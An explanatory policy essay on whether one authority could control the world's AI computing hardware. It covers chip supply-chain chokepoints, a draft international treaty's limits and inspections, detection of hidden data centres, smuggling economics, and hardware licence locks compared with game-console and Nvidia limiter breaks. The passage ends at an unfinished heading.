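# Could one authority control the world's computing hardware? Enforcement, evasion and the historical record

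## What it would take for one authority to control computing hardware

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. Training a model, which means producing it from data, takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Developers train such models on AI chips, which are processors designed for this arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024, sustains perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so training a model the size of GPT-4 would occupy about 6,400 H100s for three months. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which a 2023 American executive order made firms report their plans to the government,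 would occupy about 32,000 for the same period.

That need for hardware attracts regulators. Data and algorithms, the other two ingredients of AI, are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk quotes OpenAI researchers who call them "countable, trackable, and inspectable". Belfield adds that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, whereas the number of chips gives some warning beforehand.

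Many proposals to control computing hardware leave enforcement to each country. The more ambitious ones would create a hardware authority, a single government or international body with the power to register computing hardware, decide its permitted uses and punish evasion. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that would track the global flow of chips and check that firms use them as declared. Belfield would let a country import large numbers of advanced chips only if it met such an agency's safeguards. He acknowledges that this assumes the strongest models will keep needing ever more compute. He thinks the case for these institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, broke that link.

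### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia's chips alone supply over 60% of AI computing capacity, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. All of these designers except Huawei depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which prints their circuits on silicon wafers. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, as Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an analysis of how states could enforce agreements on AI.

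An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data as fast as it needs. Three firms make this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory on one base, a packaging step known as CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), and server makers build the packaged chips into racks.

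Each of these stages is a chokepoint, meaning that so few firms or places carry it out that whoever controls them controls the supply. Belfield compares the chip supply chain with the equipment that nuclear exporters monitor. Each type of nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the chip chain have one to three.

An authority could target AI chips more easily by inspecting CoWoS packaging lines, which handle little else, than by inspecting wafer production, where most of the chips are for phones and other products. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor production. Much of the rest goes to firms such as Apple and Qualcomm.

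China is the main exception. By early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power there, at least by the chips' rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). But the same analysis shows that Chinese companies still held just over 5% of the world's AI compute, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad, while five American firms held more than 70%.

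### Which devices?

The narrowest proposals cover only AI chips in large clusters. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project estimated that 86 sites held 44% of global AI compute. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.1 million H100s, by Epoch AI's count. Newer chips are faster than the H100, so capacity measured in H100-equivalents can exceed the number of chips. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put their capacity at 2 million H100-equivalents. The large clusters probably contain several million chips.

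A second scope covers every AI chip, whoever owns it. Epoch AI estimates that sellers had delivered roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and sales have grown fast since. A fair guess for the total is the low tens of millions of devices.

The third scope is every programmable device, which means billions of phones, laptops, games consoles and routers. Belfield cites an estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. That ratio overstates how far programmable devices outnumber AI chips, because "all chips" includes many simple components that run no programs, but the gap is still enormous.

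Most current proposals cover only the first or second scope. Belfield wants small-scale and non-AI computing mostly left alone. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only one, a draft treaty from 2025, includes export controls on chips not made for AI. It is still reasonable to worry that ordinary computers could replace AI chips. The *Asterisk* essay estimates that 10,000 MacBook Pros, costing $24 million, could do the arithmetic needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in a month. But it calls the setup infeasible in 2023, because processors must constantly exchange results during training and distance slows them down.

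### Registration, signing and attestation

Registration means keeping a record of each device, its owner and its location, and updating it whenever the device is sold or moved. Countries already do this with cars. Manufacturers mark advanced chips with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove, so a chip register could begin with those. Belfield thinks reports from only six companies would be enough to start one.

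Signing means approving a program or licence with a secret key, so that a device can check for the approval and refuse anything without it. On an iPhone, for example, a mechanism on the chip blocks applications that Apple has not authorised.

Attestation is a device's cryptographically signed statement about what it is, where it is or what it is running. For example, an inspector might send a random number to a chip in a distant data centre. The chip returns the number with a description of its software, and signs both with a key that the factory sealed inside it. The random number proves that the answer is not a recording of an earlier one.

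A register is only as complete and accurate as the reports people file. Signing and attestation move the check into the hardware, but they fail if the owner can open the chip and copy its keys or bypass the check.

### Enforceable and stable

A rule is enforceable if the authority usually prevents breaches large enough to matter, or finds them in time to stop them. An arrangement is stable if its members and the authority running it still prefer upholding it to leaving, cheating or abusing it, even as technology changes.

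A rule can be hard to evade even if those bound by it don't want to follow it. If every AI chip contained a switch that only Washington could operate, evasion might be close to impossible, but every ally would have given a foreign government power over its own industry and would have a reason to build a separate supply. A milder measure has already caused resentment. Bernabei and colleagues report that France's AI commission accused the American order of 2023 of reinforcing American dominance, even though the order consisted mostly of requests for information from firms. Driving on one side of the road is the opposite case. No police force could stop a whole population from switching sides, but none has to, because each driver gains by doing what the others do.

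### Three tasks for the enforcer

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks, and the difficulty is very unequal.

The first task is to keep declared chips within the rules. In the regime they consider sufficient, every AI chip sits in a monitored building with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and meters on the power and network cables. Inspectors can rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match, and they cut the power if doubt remains.

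The second task is to bring new chips under control, and for this the authority relies mainly on the chokepoints. It tracks each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to installation, and halts production at any factory it cannot track. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is not feasible today, because such plants are too large and complex.

The third task is to find the chips that nobody declared. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to fail first. Using Epoch AI's data, they start from a world total of 20.2 million (evidently H100-equivalents), of which 15.7 million can be traced to a named company. They think much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for.

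To find the chips, an authority would have to find the buildings that house them. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. One automated classifier of satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

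How much this matters depends on the limit the rules set. Four of the eight proposals would cap training, the draft treaty at 10^24 FLOP, another at 10^25, and the other two at 10^27. The times below assume the same practical speed per chip as before.

| H100-equivalents at one site | What shows from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts; difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
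| 10,000 | Large cooling plant on a small building | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Ordinary commercial cooling units | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | One container | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

Sites that satellites miss are too small to break a ceiling of 10^27 in any useful time, but a site that looks like a supermarket can break a ceiling of 10^24 in a month, and a larger one could do so before an inspector set out. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computation, which creates pressure for lower ceilings.

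The enforcer's position also improves with time. If no new chips leak out, the hidden stock stops growing while the declared stock keeps growing. Epoch AI found that compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that pace, a hidden stock of a million H100s, about 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025, would be less than 1% two years later. It would still be dangerous, because a million H100s working together for three months could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations, above every ceiling in the table.

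These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide hardware. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They also leave open what other states would do after finding one. Estimates of China's total computing capacity are rough even though many people are looking. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates made by different methods. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and capacity abroad, but the newsletter claims confidence only to within a factor of ten.

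### The smuggler's sum

New chips can still leak between the factory and the monitored building, and the people who divert them usually do it for money. Suppose a shipment costs a smuggler 1 and sells for 1 + *m*, where *m* is the premium, and that the authorities seize a share *p* of shipments. On average each shipment brings in (1 − *p*)(1 + *m*). Smuggling pays while that exceeds 1, which is to say while

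*p* < *m* / (1 + *m*).

A smuggler who sells goods at 50% above cost can lose one shipment in three and still break even. If the goods sell at double their cost, the smuggler can lose almost half and still make a profit. Seizures also make the goods scarcer, which raises the premium and lets smugglers absorb more losses. Enforcement can therefore act like a tax, raising the price without stopping determined buyers.

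This calculation leaves out prison and the loss of a legitimate business's reputation, either of which can matter more than losing the cargo. If being caught costs a further *f* times the value of the shipment, the limit falls to *m* / (1 + *m* + *f*). With a 50% premium and *f* equal to 2, smuggling stops being profitable once the authorities catch one shipment in seven. Customs officers may achieve more through a few serious prosecutions than through many confiscations.

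The calculation also applies poorly to a state that wants the chips for its own use, because such a buyer has no profit to protect. If it needs 10,000 chips and expects to lose a third on the way, it orders 15,000.

The same arithmetic applies equally to whisky and refrigerant gas, both of which governments have tried to control, but the facts that go into it differ from case to case. These include how many producers there are, whether inspectors can reach them all, and whether the good is as visible as a large data centre or small enough to fit in a suitcase. It also matters how badly buyers want the good, what they could use instead, who enforces the rule, and whether the enforcer wants the good too. For each case, we also ask whether the control held, for how long, and what ended it.

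## The draft treaty for an international chip authority

The most detailed plan for a hardware authority is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and no government has signed it. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose leaders believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task, would kill everyone if developers built it with today's methods. The treaty would stop the development of more capable AI everywhere, possibly for decades, but allow people to keep using existing models.

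The drafters admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty, and they call many of their figures guesses. But because they give figures, anyone can check whether the rules would work.

### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would govern the treaty. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could act only when both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would keep the records, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Either government could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

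Other members would have little say. They could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore these and adopt its own without a membership vote. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that the two countries lead the world in AI and that a small council can act quickly. They expect the council to admit a few other powerful states later.

An earlier version, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, assigned monitoring to a central international agency. The current draft leaves much of this work to American and Chinese intelligence services and requires the technical body to share everything it learns with them. In practice, the authority would consist of two rival governments monitoring each other and everyone else, while a shared office kept the register.

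### The limits on training

Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show the technical body the code and the data, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors would check that the run used only techniques on an approved list. Developers would need no permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

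Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit on training compute low. They expect models below it to be harmless with current algorithms, and they want a margin in case the algorithms improve. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit.

Many older models are free to download, so no treaty could stop people from running them. Instead, the draft treaty would ban post-training (further training of a finished model) above 10^23 FLOP for any model that predates the treaty.

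### Why sixteen chips?

The draft treaty would require any cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared building open to inspection. It is the only one of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare that would gather chips into monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Chips in different places would also count as one cluster if they worked together on a task, or if the links between them carried more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than almost any home internet connection.

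Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and send the technical body a register of each chip's type, location and, where available, serial number. They would update the register every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction.

Owners would keep their property. Large data centres could stay where they were, while smaller owners might have to send their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

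Home computers and smaller groups of chips would stay off the register. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so it would take roughly 50 to 160 PCs to reach the limit.

Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once governments have listed all the clusters, and they count on informants to report anyone who assembles a new cluster. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent. The drafters considered but decided against a formal register of these chips. They worry that a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

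A run of 10^24 FLOP would take nearly five years on 16 H100s and 29 days on 1,000. Each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days.

The drafters estimate that an undeclared cluster of 16 chips would take two years to break the treaty's main ceiling. They assume that the chips calculate with shorter, less precise numbers, which doubles their top speed, and that they spend more of their time on useful work. Since the treaty would count each of these less precise operations in full, two years is the safer figure to plan with. Either way, breaking the ceiling would take years.

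The limit on post-training is ten times lower, so it is easier to break. The same 16 chips would reach it in six months, or in ten weeks at the speed the drafters assume, although the chips' memory restricts the size of the model they could retrain.

A violator could also rent 63 garages and put 16 chips in each, for about as many chips as the cluster of 1,000. The treaty forbids linking these chips, but inspectors would have no list of the garages. The main obstacle is that training over ordinary internet connections is slow, and the treaty would ban research into speeding it up.

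### New chips and monitored buildings

New chips are easier to control, because inspectors could follow each one from the factory to a declared building. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but they would need the council's consent to sell chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues treat the machines more strictly because a country might join, build up an industry and then leave. Its AI chips would be useful for only a few years, but its factories could turn out new ones for much longer.

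The council could also cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year. The drafters want to prevent breakout, a rush to gain the forbidden capability before others can react, which a country with a large stock of spare chips could do faster. They suggest that governments could ban the production of new AI chips if tracking failed altogether. Inspectors would still have to visit the factories to make sure production had stopped.

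Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims the island and most governments don't recognise it as a state. The drafters propose that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty without signing it. Taiwan already does this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Inside the monitored buildings, inspectors must distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). With the algorithms of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so inspectors could connect the chips with slow cables. This would let people use existing models but make it impractical to train new ones. If the inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off. The drafters want people on site because they don't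 trust current chips to report their own activity accurately. They think locks built into the hardware could eventually replace some of the inspectors, but good locks are two to five years away by their estimate.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Officials would begin the search by requiring owners to report their clusters. They would then compare these reports with several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. Scher and colleagues think this would reveal even secret government projects, since most of these probably bought their chips from a supplier that kept records.

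Electricity use can also reveal large computing sites. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, and a few hundred thousand draw as much as a small city. A site of that size needs large transmission lines, which satellites can see. Other industries use as much power, so the drafters suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check for hidden computers.

The drafters rely heavily on informants. Building and running a data centre takes many people, including suppliers, electricians and cooling engineers, and some of them may fear the project they work on. The treaty would protect informants from retaliation and offer asylum to them and their families. Governments could also buy chips from owners who came forward. At home, police could pose as dealers to catch people trading illegally, though doing so abroad would offend other governments. Some of the missing chips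 are already on the black market, and the drafters estimate that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

The largest clusters come first in the drafters' timetable.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Deadline for registration | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP, at the drafters' speed | Use of satellites and power data to foreign inspectors, in the drafters' view |
|---|---|---|---|
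| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours | Both very useful |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours | Both very useful |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Satellites somewhat useful |
| 100 | Day 100 | 4 months | Neither useful |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | Neither useful |

Monitoring of each group of clusters would begin just before the group had time to complete a banned training run, except for the very largest clusters, which could finish one within hours. But the timetable only helps if owners declare their chips or the authorities find them. It also allows two years for the smallest clusters, which is hard to reconcile with the treaty's text, which gives governments 120 days to find everything above 16 H100s.

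Day 1 would follow a long preparation. The drafters sketch one possible route, in which the United States and China begin by jointly promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. Both countries would start tracking chips at home. Later they would open direct lines between senior officials and exchange confidential yearly reports that include the locations of their data centres. Next they would negotiate limits and test the inspection methods together. The full treaty would take effect only after these steps.

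Starting early matters because the hidden stock of chips may grow during any delay. The drafters doubt that any state has a large secret AI site today, but they expect governments to be more tempted to build one as they realise what advanced AI could do.

### Where the search breaks down

A chip's owner is easier to trace than its location. Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a company, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that it had located the sites of only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. Of the chips without a named owner, Epoch attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers elsewhere.

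Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so the 15% is weak evidence of what a full search could achieve.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge how far such a search could go by its "enforcement breaking point", the training limit, or the matching size of site, at which a method of enforcement stops working. For satellites, this is near 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. Such a site is recognisable by its cooling towers rather than its size, since the building can fit into 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

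Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but the pictures still show only the outside of buildings, and a government that wants to hide something can close its airspace.

Electricity records can't prove that a site is running AI, even when they show a load of 10 megawatts. A data centre draws a steady load day and night, but so do paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. A site with 100 chips draws about 100 kilowatts, which is normal for a mid-sized business with a lot of refrigeration. The inspectors also need the electricity company's help, and a cheat can avoid the company by generating its own power.

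Intercepting network traffic probably wouldn't help much either. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but that data stays inside the building, and the operator can cut the outside connection. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even at an underground site, but they have to be placed nearby, so they can be used to confirm a suspected site but not to search a whole country. Informants and documents have no such physical limits, although a small site employs fewer people and leaves fewer records.

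Scher and colleagues had reached a similar view. They consider sites of 100,000 chips easy to find and sites of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect that sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Little evidence supports either estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single study using public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

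The other two enforcement tasks don't fail in the same way. Inspectors can check chips in a monitored building whatever the legal limit. Tracking new chips gets somewhat harder as the limit falls, because a cheat needs to steal fewer. Secret factories could also become feasible once simpler chips were good enough. But Koopmanschap and Barten argue that such a factory would still be larger than the computing sites inspectors would have to find under the same limit, so the search for hidden sites would fail first.

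### If one per cent goes missing

If governments registered 99% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, 202,000 would remain unregistered. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 29,000 chip-days, so those chips could complete seven such runs every day. They could be spread over about 200 buildings of 1,000 chips each, which satellites would probably miss, and each building could break the ceiling once a month. To prevent anyone from breaking it even once a year, the authority would have to find all but about 80 of the world's chips.

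No inspectorate could do that, so the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is not enforceable if every breach counts. But a breach at that level would probably produce a weaker model than many that people can already download. Larger runs are much harder to hide:

| Hidden site | Time to match GPT-4 (2 × 10^25 FLOP) | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 19 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 2 months | 9 to 10 months |
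| 202,000 H100s | 3 days | 2 weeks |

A site with all 202,000 chips would draw about 200 megawatts, and someone would almost certainly notice it. The middle row is the dangerous case, because the site is near the limit of what satellites can find and a careful government might be able to disguise it. If only runs of 10^26 FLOP or more matter, the authority would have most of a year to find a site of 10,000 chips. The low legal ceiling gives the authority this time, although better algorithms would gradually reduce it.

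### When the suspect sits on the council

A member that suspected another of hiding chips could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to an undeclared site. The accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. Meanwhile, other members could watch the building and inspect people and vehicles as they left. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such visits a year.

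However, the council must approve every inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors. The drafters modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it.

This is a serious flaw, because the United States and China are the two countries most able to run a large secret project, and each would join only if it was confident that the other wasn't running one. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, and their treaty would leave both free to spy. It would also forbid members to interfere with one another's satellites or hide sites from those satellites.

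If spying turned up credible evidence of a forbidden project, any member could take what the drafters call protective actions. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on a data centre. Except in an emergency, a member would first have to try sanctions and other peaceful measures. It wouldn't need the council's permission to strike, though the council would review the action afterwards. The threat might deter a small country, but it is much less credible against a nuclear power, since the attacker would risk a war over a data centre it had never inspected.

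### Countries that stay out

Even if the United States and China kept their word, a third country might carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two stopped together without restraining anyone else, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Governments that foresee this may refuse to stop, because they would lose their lead to someone less careful.

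In a November 2025 post, MIRI replies that the treaty doesn't need every country. A coalition would be enough if it controlled the chips, the factories and access to cloud computing. Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders. If China, the United States and their close allies were members, no outsider could realistically build a modern chip industry of its own. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Outsiders could still rent computing power from members, but inspectors would monitor those machines too, and members could cut off the service.

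The embargo could go well beyond AI chips. Members would also need the technical body's permission to sell outsiders any other chip made with technology at least as advanced as the 28-nanometre generation, which dates from around 2011. That includes the processors in modern phones and laptops. Few countries could go without these chips for long, so the ban would put heavy pressure on them to join. Members would get access to the coalition's computers for approved uses, and poorer members would get help with the costs of monitoring.

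MIRI acknowledges that countries outside the treaty could cause trouble even without many chips. A few leading researchers might move to one, or a member might use one to hide its own forbidden work. Members would therefore ban their citizens and companies from helping forbidden research anywhere, and researchers who ignored the ban would risk arrest. Countries outside the treaty might still discover algorithms that made up for their lack of hardware, but MIRI thinks this would take them many years.

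The reply is strong as an argument about supply, because the chokepoints are real and a country without AI chips can't quickly start making them. But it depends on a few particular countries joining. If China stayed out, it would have both a large stock of chips and a growing industry to replace them. If the Netherlands or Taiwan stayed out, the coalition would lose control of a chokepoint.

The precedents are less encouraging. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with states that pursue forbidden weapons, but North Korea built its bomb despite sanctions. The drafters note that India, Pakistan and Israel also acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they believe even one superintelligence would be too many. This may be why MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) instead compares the members to a defensive military alliance.

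An embargo also does nothing at first about the chips an outsider already owns. A country with 10,000 H100s could exceed the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in three days, and its hardware would last for years. In the meantime, the coalition would have to buy the chips, destroy them, or persuade the country to give them up.

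## Hardware that runs only with a signed permission

A lock inside each AI chip might control hardware that embargoes and inspectors miss. If a chip needed regular permission from the authority to keep running, a smuggled one would stop within days or weeks, wherever it was.

Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip itself needs no internet connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that manufacturers could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls a device's basic functions. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes building it into the circuits of new chips instead.

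### How a licence works

Both designs depend on a pair of matching keys. The authority signs licences with a private key, which it keeps secret. The chip holds the public key, which can confirm a signature but can't produce one, so an owner who opened the chip would find nothing there to write licences with. Combined, the two designs work like this:

1. The manufacturer fixes the authority's public key in the chip. In the 2025 design the key is part of the wiring, so no later software can change it.
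2. When the chip powers up, a start-up program checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware and that the firmware isn't an old version without the lock. If either check fails, the chip doesn't start.
3. The chip begins with an allowance of zero. It generates a long random number, which the owner sends to the authority.
4. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number and returns it to the owner.
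5. The chip checks the signature and the number, then adds a set amount of computation to its allowance.
6. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero the chip stops until the owner obtains another licence.

The random number prevents anyone from using the same licence twice. The allowance lets the authority shut a chip down just by no longer issuing licences. It doesn't need to send an "off" signal, which an owner could block by disconnecting the chip from the outside world.

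Shorter licences would stop stolen chips sooner, but they would also make honest owners more dependent on the authority's servers. Petrie's example from 2024 covers 10^15 ticks of the chip's clock, which an H100 would use up in roughly a week. Antipov (2026), in *Сбой Xbox на сутки лишил игроков доступа даже к купленным играм*, reports that Microsoft's licence checks failed for almost a day in July 2026, and owners of its Xbox game console couldn't start games they had bought, including some on disc. A licence lasting several days would outlast a failure like that. But switching off a chip wipes its allowance, so after a power cut a whole data centre would need new licences before it could resume work.

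*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests a gentler option: a chip with an expired license runs at reduced capacity. At 1% of normal speed, 10,000 unlicensed chips would do the work of 100 chips at full speed.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie guesses that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept for the firmware version in three months and something sturdier in six. But this version relies on a few checks, and an attacker with physical access to the chip may need to defeat only one of them.

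The 2025 design therefore spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block checks the licence independently and controls a function the chip needs, such as adding numbers or moving data between parts. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

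Every block has its own random number, and the numbers are long enough that they practically never repeat. If the authority licensed a million chips with a thousand blocks each, twice a day for five years, it would sign nearly 4 trillion licences, and the chance that the next number matched an earlier one would be about 1 in 10^26.

Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. His main assumed adversary is a secret project outside government, with perhaps a billion dollars and expert hardware engineers. A more ambitious version of the design would also withstand a state that holds the chips and openly tries to unlock them.

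The figure of 10,000 matters because the lock works mainly by making each chip slow to unlock. If one laboratory needed a day per chip, it would take 27 years to unlock 10,000. A state with a hundred such laboratories could do it in a hundred days. Achieving the aim would not prevent smaller violations, since a thousand unlocked H100s are enough to break the draft treaty's training limit.

Extra blocks add little protection if they all share the same design error. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography. The authority's private key is another shared weakness, because anyone who copied it could license every chip that accepts its signature. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign each licence, which raises the question of who those parties should be.

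Nobody has built a chip that runs only with a signed permission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and classifies off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

### What happened to locked game consoles

Game consoles offer the best evidence of how well such locks resist attack, because companies have sold tens of millions of consoles to people with a reason to break the locks. Console makers earn much of their money from games, so they design their machines to run only software they have signed.

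The table lists the first public break of each console's start-up code or signing system, on which the rest of its security depends. Most of the dates come from *Breaking the console*, a history by Prado, an engineer who trains people to build secure devices.

| Console | Release | Public break | Kind of fault | Could the maker repair units already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Xbox | 2001 | 2002 | A researcher recovered the secret start-up code | Not fully, since the code was fixed in a chip |
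| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | December 2010 | An error in Sony's signatures exposed its private key | Only partly; Sony couldn't easily withdraw the key |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | A hardware weakness during start-up | No, but it affects only the 2013 model |
| Nintendo Switch | 2017 | 2018 | A programming error in permanent start-up code | No; Nintendo corrected later models |

The Xbox One did far better than the others. Chen (2019), a Microsoft engineer who worked on it, claimed in the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that hackers had broken every earlier console, but that the Xbox One had lasted almost six years. It then lasted more than six further years, until the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented his break at a conference in March 2026. According to Pure Xbox (2026), the break requires several changes to the hardware and is very difficult to carry out.

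Prado notes that researchers had already broken into part of the Xbox One's operating system in 2024, so some headlines were wrong to call this the console's first hack. TechSpot more carefully calls Gaasedelen's work the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. People also had less reason to attack this console. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* (2026) points out that Microsoft offers a developer mode, which lets owners run some of their own programs without defeating the console's security.

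An AI chip falls behind the newest models within about four years, so protection that held for twelve years would last long enough, but protection that held for only one, as on the first Xbox and the Switch, would not. How easily a break spreads also matters. After the PlayStation 3 break, one person published Sony's private key, which let anyone sign programs that the consoles would accept. On the Xbox One, a skilled person has to repeat the break on each machine.

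Most owners never modify a console. Doing so could ruin it, and they may lose access to online services. Prado gives the example of the PlayStation 4, whose owners lose access to Sony's online network if they break the lock. An AI company that unlocked its chips could similarly lose repairs, updates and customers.

But a buyer of AI chips could spend far more on breaking the lock than any console owner could. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $300 million, so spending $30 million on this would add only a tenth to the bill. A secret laboratory also wouldn't present its results at a conference, so the authority might not learn that the lock had failed.

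### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Consoles run only approved programs. In 2021 Nvidia tried something harder, restricting one kind of program while allowing all others. Graphics cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, earning coins by doing calculations for its network. Nvidia wanted more cards to reach gamers, so in February it released the RTX 3060, which detected Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half.

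Nvidia had described a secure link between the card's chip, firmware and driver, the software through which a computer operates the card. In March the company itself released a test driver that removed the limit on some cards. It withdrew the driver, but people had already made copies.

Nvidia extended the limiter to other cards that spring, and by August miners had recovered much of the lost speed. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards, about 15 months after the first one went on sale. Ethereum stopped using mining four months later.

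The limiter still slowed miners for more than a year, during most of the shortage. That might be enough for an authority that wanted to delay a training run. But the episode also shows that whoever controls a lock can open it by accident, and that they can't recall copies of the software after correcting the mistake.

### Can a computer exclude one kind of program?

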